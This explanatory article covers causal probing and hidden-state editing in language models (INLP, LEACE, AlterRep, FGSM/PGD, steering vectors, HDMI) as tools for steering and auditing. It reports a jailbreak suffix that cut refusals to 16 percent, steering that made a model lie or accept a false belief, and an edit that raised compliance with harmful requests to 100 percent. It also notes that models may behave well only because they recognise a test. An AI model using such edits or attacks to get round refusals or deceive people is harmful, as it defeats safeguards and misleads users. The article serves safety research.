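# Causal probing as a safety tool: steering and auditing language models, and how far the edits can be trusted

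## What causal probing is and why it is proposed for safety work

In causal probing, a researcher trains a small classifier to read some property from a language model's internal numbers, uses the classifier to change those numbers so that they encode a different value of the property, and then checks whether the model's output changes. The method came from research on how models handle grammar. Safety researchers became interested in these edits because they might change a model's behavior and might show what that behavior depends on. Both uses require the edit to do what the researcher thinks it does, which is hard to establish.

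### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these lists. Each layer computes a new list for every token, drawing on the lists of other tokens. The list for one token after one layer is a hidden state, written h. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, according to *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of how models fail on medical questions. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 hidden states, or about 1.3 million unlabeled numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

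A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the standard method. The researcher runs the model on sentences with known labels (singular or plural subject, say), saves the hidden states from one layer, and trains the classifier to predict the label from the hidden state alone. The model stays frozen. The simplest probe is linear. It computes w · h + b, where h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a single number. It predicts "plural" if the result is above zero and "singular" if it is below. The weights w also define a direction in the space of hidden states. Moving h along that direction makes the probe predict "plural" with more confidence, so the probe can also be used to edit hidden states.

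Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) defines this as the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen example with the property above a randomly chosen example without it. Suppose a deception probe scores two deceptive answers 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers 0.6 and 0.1. The deceptive answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a deceptive and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on a chosen threshold above which a score counts as "deceptive", and a threshold that suits one probe or dataset may not suit another.

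### Why a readable property may go unused

A high probe score shows that information about a property is in the model's hidden state, but not that the model uses it, since later layers may ignore it. In Belinkov's account of the recipe, the model and the probe are trained separately, for different tasks, and the probe's training does not use the model's predictions.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a probe's success can also be misleading, because the probe may be detecting something merely correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. Two probes can be equally accurate but point in different directions. In the medical study, directions from probe weights and directions from contrasts between examples classified failures about equally well (51.2 and 51.5 percent) but differed geometrically. These accuracy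 figures would not help someone who wanted to edit the property choose between the two directions.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) shows that a probe can read a property from a model that does not need it for its task. The models learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Ravichander and colleagues trained some models only on pairs in which both sentences have a singular subject, about 102,000 of the original 393,000 pairs. Subject number was the same in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes trained to read subject number from these models still reached 76 to 80 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. Accuracy was nearly the same, 77 to 82 percent, for models trained on an equally large mixed sample.

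Part of the explanation is that the models started with pretrained word vectors, which already encode a good deal of grammar. When models started with random word vectors instead, probe accuracy fell to between 67 and 70 percent, still well above chance. These were small networks of a type now rarely used, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current models, but the logical point does not depend on model size.

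*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) was an early and influential attempt to read and control properties such as honesty and harmfulness in chat models. The researchers found a direction in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, that separated harmful from harmless instructions with more than 90 percent accuracy. They then added to the instructions a string of nonsense text that attackers use to get past a model's refusals. The model now refused only 16 percent of harmful instructions, although the direction still separated harmful from harmless ones with more than 90 percent accuracy.

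Reading the signal along this direction could not show whether the direction influenced refusals, so Zou and colleagues amplified the signal. Refusals of harmful instructions under the same attack rose from 16 to 83 percent, while the share of benign instructions that the model followed fell from 98 to 92 percent. The direction could therefore influence refusal, but at its natural strength it had not been enough to make the model refuse most of the harmful instructions.

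### From reading to editing

Causal probing turns this kind of intervention into a general procedure. The standard example is about grammar and appears in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024), which tests the procedure on BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words. The input is "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where [MASK] marks the missing word. English grammar requires "locks" because the subject, "boy", is singular. If BERT chooses "locks" by using an internal record that the subject is singular, then changing that record to plural should change the answer to "lock".

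1. Run BERT on many sentences whose subjects have known number, save the hidden state at the gap from one chosen layer, and train a probe to tell singular from plural.
2. Run BERT on the test sentence up to that layer. The probe should read the hidden state at the gap as "singular".
3. Use the probe to change this hidden state into a new one that encodes "plural". There are several algorithms for this step.
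4. Put the new hidden state in place of the old one and let BERT finish its computation.
5. Compare the probabilities of "locks" and "lock" with those from the unedited run.

Before any edit, BERT assigns the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in 98.62 percent of the test sentences, so there is a consistent behaviour for an edit to disrupt. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an edit changes the probability of "locks" from 0.60 to 0.04 and that of "lock" from 0.01 to 0.55. That would be evidence that the verb form BERT predicts depends on what the edit changed.

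If the probabilities hardly change, the result is harder to interpret. BERT may not use subject number at this point. Or it may use it, but a later layer retrieves the number again from the hidden state of "boy", which the edit left unchanged. Or the edit may have changed what the probe reads but not what BERT uses. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) raises this last concern about probe-based edits in general, since a probe's boundary between singular and plural may differ from the model's.

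The sentence includes "keys", a plural noun right next to the gap that has no bearing on the verb. In real text, however, the number of such a noun is correlated with the number of the subject. Among the test sentences with a noun between the subject and the gap, that noun is plural after about one in seven singular subjects and about two in seven plural subjects. A probe for the subject's number can therefore gain a little accuracy by also using the other noun's number, and an edit based on that probe may alter both. This is why Canby and colleagues ask that an edit change the target property fully (completeness) and leave other properties alone (selectivity).

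The edit in this example is a counterfactual edit because it replaces one value of the property with another. The alternative, concept removal, tries to erase the property's value entirely, so that the hidden state at the gap would encode neither singular nor plural.

### Two uses in safety work

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 research agenda, lists auditing AI systems for unsafe cognition and controlling their behaviour as separate applications of interpretability research. The distinction is useful for causal probing too, because a failed edit has different consequences in each case.

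The first use is steering, which means editing a model's hidden states while it runs to change what it does. The ambition to do this comes mainly from Zou and colleagues. They found most of their directions with an unsupervised method rather than a classifier trained on labels, but, as in causal probing, they used the directions both to read a property and to edit it. For honesty, they had a model process the same true statements under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to be dishonest, then extracted the main direction of difference. Adding this direction to the hidden states made the model answer truthfully even when the prompt told it to lie, and subtracting it made an otherwise honest model lie.

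Zou and colleagues tried the same approach on beliefs and on bias. One edit made LLaMA-2-Chat-13B place the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still place the Louvre in Paris. A developer who could reliably replace a true belief with a false one could also do the reverse. On bias, they asked the same model to describe a typical patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. It described a woman in 97 percent of cases and a black woman in 60 percent. After they subtracted a direction for bias, the figures fell to 55 and 13 percent. Such edits are attractive for safety work because they act on the inside of the model. Zou and colleagues suspected that ordinary safety training may hide a bias without removing it, because asking for a succinct answer was enough to bring a biased response back.

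That suspicion leads to the second use, auditing, which means examining a model for dispositions or reasons that its ordinary outputs may not show. This use goes back to *Amnesic Probing*, in which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) reasoned that if a model uses a property for a task, removing the property should make the model worse at the task, and that if removal makes little difference, the property was not contributing much. They offered the method as a "debugging and analysis tool" and applied it to BERT, removing properties such as part of speech and measuring how well the model still predicted words. How accurately a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much removing it hurt word prediction.

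They also added two controls, which any audit of this type needs in some form. The first removed the same number of random directions, to check that the damage did not come just from deleting part of the hidden state. The second gave the missing property back to the model and retrained its last step, to check whether that one property accounted for the damage. They cautioned that their method removes only what a linear probe can find, so it only approximates removing the property itself.

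Elazar and colleagues studied grammar, but an auditor would use the same method to check whether a model that ranks job applicants acts on their gender, or whether a model behaves well because it has recognised a test. Asking the model is not enough, because the reasoning that models write out does not always match the reasoning that produced the answer, as Bajwa and Poesio note.

Steering can succeed without anyone knowing how the unedited model works. If an edit makes the outputs honest and does no damage, the developer has what they wanted, even if the edit works through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. An audit uses the edited model to draw conclusions about the unedited one, so it matters whether both use the same mechanism. Zou and colleagues compared several directions for "utility", meaning how desirable a situation is. The direction from logistic regression, a standard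 linear probe, predicted utility most accurately, but adding or subtracting it changed the model's text little or not at all. A direction from differences between prompts predicted utility well and steered well, yet removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. That second direction is useful for steering, but an auditor who took its steering power as proof that the model depends on it would be wrong, or would at least have to explain why removing it didn't noticeably reduce accuracy.

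An edit that does nothing is also harder to notice in auditing than in steering, where the failure is usually obvious because the unwanted behaviour remains. If an auditor tries to remove gender information from a model but the edit does nothing, the rankings stay the same and the model appears not to use gender, even if it does.

When someone reports that an edit "works", they may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

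1. The edit changed the representation. The hidden state now encodes "plural" where it encoded "singular". The usual evidence is a second probe, trained separately from the one that made the edit. This claim concerns the model's internal numbers only, and it could be true of a model whose output did not change at all.
2. The edit changed behaviour as intended. BERT now answers "lock", and not some word that fits neither version of the sentence. The evidence has to come from outputs. A change in output does not establish the first claim in return, since an edit can also shift the answer by disturbing something other than its target.
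3. The change will hold in deployment without harm elsewhere. Evidence for this has to come from inputs unlike those on which the researcher built the edit, and from behaviour that the edit was never meant to touch. When Zou and colleagues steered LLaMA-2-Chat-13B towards happiness, its tone changed as they intended. Its rate of compliance with a set of 500 harmful instructions also went from 0 to 100 percent.

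## How the edits to hidden states are computed

Each edit takes a hidden state h and returns a new one, h′, with the same number of entries. The methods differ in how they choose the direction and size of the change. To illustrate with a two-entry hidden state, let h = (2, 1), and let a linear probe for subject number have weights w = (0.6, 0.8) and bias b = 0. Since w has length 1, w · h measures how far h extends in the direction of w, which is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. This is above zero, so the probe predicts "plural", which is right for "the boys with the key [MASK] the door".

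The part of h that lies along w is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6), a remainder at right angles to w. For this remainder the probe's result is exactly zero, so it favours neither answer. That is concept removal in its simplest form:

h′ = h − (w · h)w

The simplest counterfactual edit subtracts the same part twice. This gives h′ = (−0.4, −2.2), the mirror image of h across the probe's boundary. Now w · h′ = −2, so the probe predicts "singular". Both edits leave the remainder unchanged.

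### Concept removal

One removal disables one probe, but a new probe trained on the edited states can often still detect the property, because several directions may each carry part of it. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which therefore repeats the removal.

1. Collect hidden states with known labels and train a linear classifier to predict the label.
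2. Remove the classifier's direction from every hidden state.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited states and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The removals combine into one matrix P, and the edit is h′ = Ph. Each new direction is at right angles to all earlier ones, so a later round cannot undo an earlier one. The strength setting is the rank, meaning the number of directions removed. For a property with two values, each round removes one direction. In the two-number example, a second round would leave (0, 0), erasing all the information. BERT-base has 768 numbers per hidden state, so more rounds are possible, but each one still erases some information. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender from a set of word vectors.

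They also noticed that the result holds for a dataset as a whole but may fail within part of it. For example, gender might be unreadable across a whole collection of biographies but still readable among those of nurses. In their experiments on predicting professions, they therefore trained each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession.

The first round leaves so much behind because the classifier's direction can differ from the direction between the two class averages. Suppose plural states average (1.5, 2) and singular states average (−1.5, −2). The mean difference is then (3, 4), which points the same way as w. If both numbers in the hidden state are equally noisy, a classifier fitted by least squares will find that direction. But if the first number has a variance of 20 across sentences and the second a variance of 5, with no correlation between them, the classifier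 relies mainly on the less noisy second number, and its direction is about (0.18, 0.98). Removing that direction leaves the two averages (2.17, −0.41) apart, and the next classifier can use this gap.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) gives a related explanation for support vector machines, the type of classifier that INLP's inventors mostly used. These classifiers base their boundary on the outermost points of each group and ignore most of the points inside. The paper's alternative, mean projection, skips the classifier and removes the difference between the group means directly. In the example, one projection along (0.6, 0.8) moves both averages to (0, 0), regardless of the noise. On the gender task, mean projection needed one projection, compared with 10 to 15 for INLP.

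Mean projection has no strength setting to tune. A property with n values needs n − 1 projections, although the version in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) uses n, each along the direction from the average of all other classes to the average of one class. In that paper, removing a grammatical property with 41 values from BERT took 41 projections with mean projection and 779 with INLP. Mean projection's weakness is that a few extreme hidden states can shift an average and tilt the direction.

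R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) searches for the directions to remove instead of collecting them one at a time. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set the problem up as a game between a linear predictor with weights θ and a projection P that removes k directions:

min over θ, max over P, of the sum of loss(y, θ · Px)

Here x is a hidden state and y its label. The goal is to find a projection P that keeps the loss large even when the predictor's weights θ are chosen to minimise it. A mixture of two projections is usually not a projection, which rules out standard optimisation, so R-LACE relaxes the problem by allowing these mixtures too. It alternates between a gradient step on θ that lowers the loss and a gradient step on P that raises it, and after each round it moves P back to the nearest allowed matrix. Ravfogel and colleagues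 advise choosing the smallest value of the strength setting, k, that makes the loss as large as it can be.

For linear regression, the game has an exact solution, which is to remove a single direction, the covariance between hidden state and label. INLP's first direction is generally different, so INLP may remove more dimensions than necessary. For a property with two values, the covariance direction is again the mean difference, once the states are centred on their average.

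LEACE, from *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023), also removes the difference between averages, but with the smallest possible average change to the hidden states. It has a closed form, so nothing needs training:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Reading from the right, the formula subtracts the average state μ and applies W, a "whitening" matrix that rescales the space so that every direction has the same variance. P keeps only the part that correlates with the property, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from h. For a property with two values, with d for the mean difference and Σ for the covariance matrix of the hidden states, this simplifies to:

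h′ = h − [d · Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / d · Σ⁻¹d] d

LEACE therefore moves the state along the mean difference, as mean projection does, but uses a different direction, Σ⁻¹d, to calculate how far to move it. This direction accounts for the noise. With the variances of 20 and 5 from before, LEACE turns (2, 1) into about (1.10, −0.21), while mean projection gives (0.8, −0.6). Over the whole dataset, the average squared change is about 6.8 with LEACE and 10.4 with mean projection.

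This is consistent with the fact that an orthogonal projection (one that moves each point at right angles to the target surface) reaches the nearest point on that surface. Removing the property determines which direction must disappear, but not which surface the edited states end up on, and LEACE uses the one that requires the least movement. As a result, a single edited state can still have a component along w (here 0.49). But the plural and singular averages no longer differ, which is enough to stop any linear classifier from beating a constant guess.

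LEACE needs labelled hidden states, but only to compute averages and covariances, which a researcher can update batch by batch without storing the states. This makes it practical to edit every layer, a procedure that *LEACE* introduces as concept scrubbing. The edits have to be fitted in order because each one changes the states that later layers receive. The researcher fits and applies the first layer's edit, runs the edited states through to the next layer, and fits the next edit there. The experiments fitted these edits on about 4.2 million tokens.

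All four methods target information that a linear classifier can detect. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) first applies a version of LEACE to align the groups' averages, then learns a further projection meant to make their full distributions match.

### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit has to put something in place of what it removes. AlterRep does this by reusing the directions that INLP found. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, split h into the remainder hN, which INLP would keep, and one component along each INLP direction. They then give every component the sign that goes with the desired value. With each w scaled to length 1, their formulas are equivalent to:

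- singular: h′ = hN − α × (sum over all directions of |w · h|w)
- plural: h′ = hN + α × (sum over all directions of |w · h|w)

With one direction and α = 1, the singular formula gives (0.8, −0.6) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.4, −2.2), the mirror image from the start of the section. A state that is already singular stays where it is at α = 1. A larger α pushes states further to the desired side, and α = 4 gives (−4, −7). Because the INLP directions are at right angles, flipping one component does not change the others. Ravfogel and colleagues use this to prove that every original INLP classifier will predict the new value. The proof leaves out the constant b, so it covers only classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin.

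In the appendix of the preprint by Canby and colleagues, the last factor of the formula is h, where the original has w. That version would turn (2, 1) into (−3.2, −2.6) at α = 1, reversing the remainder as well as the subject number. The h is almost certainly a misprint, since the surrounding text describes the original method.

Ravfogel and colleagues used AlterRep to test whether BERT keeps track of relative clauses, as in "the skater the officers love [MASK] happy". They edited only the hidden state at the [MASK] position, in one layer at a time, with eight INLP directions and α = 4. Nearby values of α gave similar results, but at α = 8 the edit also began to cause errors in control sentences, where it should have had no effect. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that a large α can produce hidden states unlike any the model normally computes.

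A nonlinear probe has no single direction to flip, because the change that most affects its prediction varies from one hidden state to another. Gradient-based edits therefore compute the change separately for each state. The probe's loss measures how badly its prediction fits a chosen value, such as "singular". The gradient of the loss with respect to h gives, for each number in h, how fast the loss rises as that number increases. Moving h a small step against the gradient raises the probability that the probe assigns to "singular". An early version in *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) repeated such steps until it met a stopping rule, such as the loss falling below a threshold. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) notes that this method did not limit the total change to h.

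The gradient-based edits that Canby and colleagues tested do have a limit, ε. No single number in h may change by more than ε. The algorithms come from work on adversarial attacks, which are small input changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The simplest is FGSM (fast gradient sign method), which takes one step:

h′ = h − ε × sign(gradient of the loss for the target value)

"Sign" replaces each number in the gradient with +1 or −1, so every number in h moves by exactly ε. In the example, both weights in w are positive, so both entries of the gradient are positive. With ε = 1 the edit gives (1, 0), where w · h′ = 0.6, and the probe still predicts "plural". With ε = 1.5 it gives (0.5, −0.5), where w · h′ = −0.1, just across the probe's decision boundary. This second edit also shrinks the part of h at right angles to w from 1 to 0.7, so even with a linear probe, FGSM changes parts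 of h that the probe doesn't use. In BERT-base, where h has 768 numbers, the total length of the step is about 28 times ε.

PGD (projected gradient descent) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

h(t+1) = clip[h(t) − a × sign(gradient at h(t))]

Here a is the step size, and "clip" moves any number more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Canby and colleagues used 40 steps. With a linear probe, the gradient's signs never change, so given enough steps PGD ends where FGSM does. With a nonlinear probe, PGD can follow a curved boundary. Canby and colleagues also tested AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, including a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

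Their appendix has a plus sign where these formulas have a minus. Their main text describes the edits as minimising the loss for the counterfactual value, which requires a minus, and *What if This Modified That?* also uses gradient descent. A plus sign would be right if the loss were for the property's present value, since raising that loss moves the state away from that value. If the property has only two values, raising the loss for the present value gives the same step as lowering the loss for the counterfactual one. With three or more values, the steps can differ, because moving away from the present value does not necessarily move the state towards the counterfactual one.

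### Steering by adding a vector

The simplest edit to run adds the same vector v to every hidden state it touches:

h′ = h + cv

The number c sets the strength of the edit, and its sign sets the direction. If v is the mean difference (3, 4), then c = −1 moves the example state from (2, 1) to (−1, −3), well into "singular". With c = −0.8, the state moves to (−0.4, −2.2), the same point AlterRep gives. But the two methods give different results for the plural state (4, 2), which has w · h = 4. Steering with c = −0.8 moves it to (1.6, −1.2), right on the boundary, while AlterRep moves it to (−0.8, −4.4). Steering also pushes states that were already singular further into "singular". A fixed vector can therefore be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others.

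For v, a developer can use either the mean difference or the weights of a probe, and these can point in quite different directions. In the example with unequal noise, the least-squares classifier's direction was about (0.18, 0.98). This direction separates plural from singular well because it gives little weight to the noisy first number. But adding it to a hidden state changes almost only the second number, while real plural and singular states differ in both. This may partly explain why Zou and colleagues found that the logistic regression direction for "utility" predicted well but hardly changed the model's text.

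Computing either vector requires labelled examples or pairs of contrasting prompts, but it only has to be done once. Each edit is then a single addition. To change a whole answer, a developer adds the vector at every token the model generates, often in more than one layer.

### Following the model's own output

All the edits so far get their direction from labelled hidden states, either through a probe or through averages. HDMI (hidden-state driven margin intervention), the method that Khorasani and colleagues propose, gets it from the model's own word scores. For each input the researcher names a source word, which the model now prefers, and a target word, which it should prefer after the edit. The margin is the target's score minus the source's score. HDMI raises it with K steps of size α:

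h ← h + α × (gradient of the margin at h)

In the last layer, each word's score is the dot product of h and that word's row in the model's output matrix, so the gradient is just the target's row minus the source's row. This difference doesn't depend on h, so HDMI amounts to adding a fixed vector for each pair of words. In earlier layers the gradient depends on h, and the researcher has to backpropagate through the layers in between to compute it.

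Suppose the output matrix has the row (3, 0) for "lock" and (1, 1) for "locks" (invented figures). At h = (2, 1) the scores are 6 and 3, so the model picks "lock", the right form for a plural subject. The gradient of the margin is (1, 1) − (3, 0) = (−2, 1). One step with α = 1 gives h′ = (0, 2), where "lock" scores 0 and "locks" scores 2, so the model now picks "locks".

An edit chosen only to raise the score of "locks" would have left "lock" ahead. A step along the row for "locks", (1, 1), leads to (3, 2) and raises the score of "locks" to 5, but it also raises the score of "lock" to 9. Khorasani and colleagues prove that for an edit of a given length in the last layer, moving along the difference between the two rows increases the margin most.

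In this example, the probe and the model disagree after both edits. At (0, 2), the model answers "locks", but w · h′ = 1.6, so the probe still predicts "plural". At AlterRep's (−0.4, −2.2), the probe predicts "singular", but "lock" scores −1.2 and "locks" −2.6, so the model still answers "lock". The figures were chosen to produce this result, and experiments are needed to find out how often real models and probes disagree in this way.

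HDMI's independence from probes is a drawback for auditing, because the method looks for whatever change to h will switch the words. A switched word is therefore weak evidence that the model normally chooses the verb by subject number. In the example, the step (−2, 1) reflects the difference between two words in the output matrix, and information about subject number entered only through the choice of those words.

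HDMI changes one hidden state in one layer for one next-word prediction. Khorasani and colleagues also describe a lookahead version for editing longer texts, which acts at every generated token. It adds up the margins at upcoming positions where the user wants a different word, then adjusts the current hidden state to raise the total. Picking a single next word would block the gradient, so for this calculation the method feeds the model a probability-weighted average of word vectors.

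### Settings, data and where each edit acts

| Edit | Strength setting | What the researcher supplies | Where it usually acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Rank (directions removed) | Labelled hidden states, a new classifier each round | One layer, at one token or all of them |
| R-LACE | Rank k | Labelled hidden states, joint training of predictor and projection | One layer, at one token or all of them |
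| Mean projection | None; the number of classes fixes the rank | Labelled hidden states, for averages only | One layer, at one token or all of them |
| LEACE | None; the correlations with the label fix the rank | Labelled hidden states, for averages and covariances | One layer, or every layer in concept scrubbing |
| AlterRep | α, plus the number of INLP directions | INLP's classifiers and the desired value | One layer, at one token |
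| FGSM and PGD | ε (PGD also has a step size and a number of steps) | A trained probe, the desired value and a gradient for each state | One layer, at one token |
| Adding a vector | c | Labelled examples or contrasting prompts, used once | Every generated token, often in several layers |
| HDMI | α and the number of steps K | Source and target words for each input, no probe | One layer, at one token; every generated token in the lookahead version |

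The strength settings use different scales. In AlterRep, α multiplies a distance that differs from state to state, while in HDMI it multiplies a gradient. An ε of 0.1 limits the change to each number in the hidden state separately, so the total change can still be large. Comparing two methods at one setting each can therefore mislead. Canby and colleagues instead ran each method over a range of settings, with ranks from 0 to 40 and values of ε from 0.005 to 5.

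An edit made before the last layer may leave the model's output unchanged even if the model uses the property, because a later layer may copy the property back from an unedited token. When Canby and colleagues measured changes in BERT's answers, they avoided this problem by editing the last layer, since no later layer could copy the property back. Concept scrubbing deals with it by editing every token in every layer, but this makes many more changes to the model's computation.

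## What mathematics can and cannot guarantee about an edit

The strongest proof about any of these edits concerns concept removal and gives the exact condition under which a linear classifier can learn nothing about a property from a set of hidden states. It does not show whether a language model, which is not linear, can still use the property, or whether the edit damaged something else.

### The erasure theorem

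*LEACE* proves that these two statements are equivalent:

1. No linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, whichever convex loss is used.
2. The mean hidden state is the same for every value of the property.

A constant guess assigns the same probabilities, such as the overall shares of singular and plural subjects, to every hidden state. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their losses. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is convex.

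If the plural and singular states have the same mean, no linear predictor can do better than the best constant guess. Because the loss is convex, a linear predictor's average loss over the plural states is at least its loss at their mean, and the same is true for the singular states. The predictor has only one output at the shared mean, so always guessing that output does at least as well.

The proof of the other direction starts from the best constant guess, which assigns "plural" its overall frequency p. At that guess, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the probe's weights is −p(1 − p) × (plural mean − singular mean). If the means differ, a small step along the mean difference lowers the loss, so some linear predictor beats the constant guess. The theorem covers both mean projection and LEACE, since both make the means equal.

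The guarantee is about loss, so a linear predictor can still be accurate after the edit. Suppose a hidden state is a single number. Of the plural states, 90 percent are at 1 and 10 percent at −9. Of the singular states, 90 percent are at −1 and 10 percent at 9. Both groups have a mean of zero, so no linear predictor has a lower loss than a constant guess. But the rule "plural if above zero" is right 90 percent of the time. Its few mistakes are so far from zero that the loss they add cancels what the correct predictions save. Real hidden states may seldom be this lopsided. *LEACE* tested the method on gender in BERT's hidden states, and the accuracy of logistic regression fell to chance.

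The theorem also limits how selective an edit can be. The number of a nearby noun, such as "keys", is correlated with the number of the subject, so a feature that records it has a different average for plural and singular subjects. Because the guarantee requires equal averages, the edit has to change this feature too. The only way to avoid this is to fit the edit on data in which the two properties are uncorrelated.

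Two edits can both satisfy the theorem and do very different amounts of damage. *LEACE* compares LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), an orthogonal projection that also equalises the means. It reports LLaMA-7B's loss, in bits per byte of text, after each method removes part of speech from every layer. The loss was 0.69 both without any edit and after the removal of random directions. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, which is worse than predicting each token from its frequency alone (2.90). Judging by the increase in loss, a researcher who had only SAL would estimate the model's dependence on part of speech at more than twice the LEACE figure. LEACE's own figure may also include some damage to other information, and the theorem gives no way to tell how much.

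### What later layers can recover

Two classes can have the same mean hidden state and still differ in a way that a nonlinear probe could detect. Suppose singular subjects produce the hidden states (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, and plural subjects produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally often. Both means are (0, 0), so a linear probe learns nothing. But the two coordinates have the same sign exactly when the subject is singular.

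One more layer can bring this information back into a linear form. Many networks use units that replace negative inputs with zero. If one such unit receives the sum of the two numbers and another receives the negative of that sum, their outputs add up to 2 for every singular state and 0 for every plural one, a difference that any linear probe can read.

*LEACE* states that a model can't use a property if no classifier in some family can predict it better than a constant guess, provided that the family is expressive enough compared with the model. Linear classifiers are much less expressive than a stack of layers, so defeating them doesn't guarantee that the model can't use the property. Concept scrubbing helps by erasing the property again at the input to each layer, but a layer can still use nonlinear traces within its own computation. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can remove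 all nonlinear traces without destroying other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the hidden state could hold the property in encrypted form.

Even a single linear layer can recover an erased property if it chooses among several classes. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, first prove that this can't happen with two classes, assuming classifiers that output only two levels of probability. If a linear classifier can't read gender from the edited states, then the yes-or-no answers of another linear classifier, trained on those states for a different task, can't reveal gender either. Anyone using a yes-or-no answer can only keep it, reverse it or ignore it, and the result is still a linear rule.

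The guarantee fails with four classes. In the earlier example with four hidden states, each class can have a weight vector pointing at one state: (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) or (1, −1). The class with the highest score then identifies the state, and therefore whether the subject is singular or plural. Each score is linear, but picking the highest is a nonlinear step. Ravfogel and colleagues generalise this example and test it on short biographies. They removed gender from BERT's hidden states with R-LACE, then looked for classifiers whose choice of class would reveal it. Classifiers with four to eight classes recovered almost all of the gender information.

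These classifiers were trained specifically to leak gender, so the result shows that leaks are possible, not that an ordinary classifier would have one. In the two-class tests, classifiers trained to predict professions leaked much less than those trained to leak. The result still undermines an argument that earlier work on concept removal relied on, because a language model's final step chooses among thousands of tokens. The argument was that this step can't recover an erased property because it is linear.

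### When a probe uses the wrong feature

Besides removing too little, an edit can remove the wrong thing, because a probe can use features that are merely correlated with its target. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can do this even when the correct features alone would give perfect accuracy.

Suppose that the first number in a hidden state depends only on the subject, and the second only on the nearby noun:

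| Subject | Nearby noun | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| plural | plural | (1, 1) |
| plural | singular | (3, −1) |
| singular | singular | (−1, −1) |
| singular | plural | (−3, 1) |

The sign of the first number always gives the right answer. If a probe used only this number, the closest examples, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), would be at a distance of 1 from its boundary. But a support vector machine chooses the boundary that is as far as possible from the closest examples. Here its weights are (0.71, 0.71), which put all four states at a distance of 1.41. This probe gives the noun as much weight as the subject, although the noun adds no accuracy and agrees with the subject only half the time.

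Removing this direction turns (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0), and (3, −1) into (2, −2). In sentences with a singular nearby noun, the second number used to be −1 for both singular and plural subjects. After the edit, it is 0 for singular subjects and −2 for plural ones. A later classifier that uses only the second number could not distinguish singular from plural subjects before the edit, but now it can. Kumar and colleagues prove that INLP causes this kind of mixing in its first round, that later rounds can't undo it, and that enough rounds can erase everything. In their experiments, they started with classifiers that did not use the concept, and INLP either made them use it or lowered their accuracy on the main task. An auditor who saw accuracy fall might wrongly conclude that the original classifier had depended on the concept.

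The lemma applies only when the correct features separate the classes perfectly, the correlated feature separates the examples closest to the boundary, and the probe maximises its margin. Logistic regression meets the last condition only in the limit of endless training. Other edits may avoid the problem. In the table, the class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so mean projection would remove exactly the first number. If the noun and the subject are correlated, however, the means differ in both numbers and mean projection loses this advantage.

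Canby and colleagues reply that critics had demonstrated these failures only for linear concept removal, and only by testing whether a classifier could learn to use the property after the edit. Causal probing tests whether an existing model, with its weights frozen, already uses it. The two tests can give different results. *LEACE* measured the gap in a profession classifier's correct predictions between men and women with the same profession. Erasing gender reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier on the edited states raised it to 0.158.

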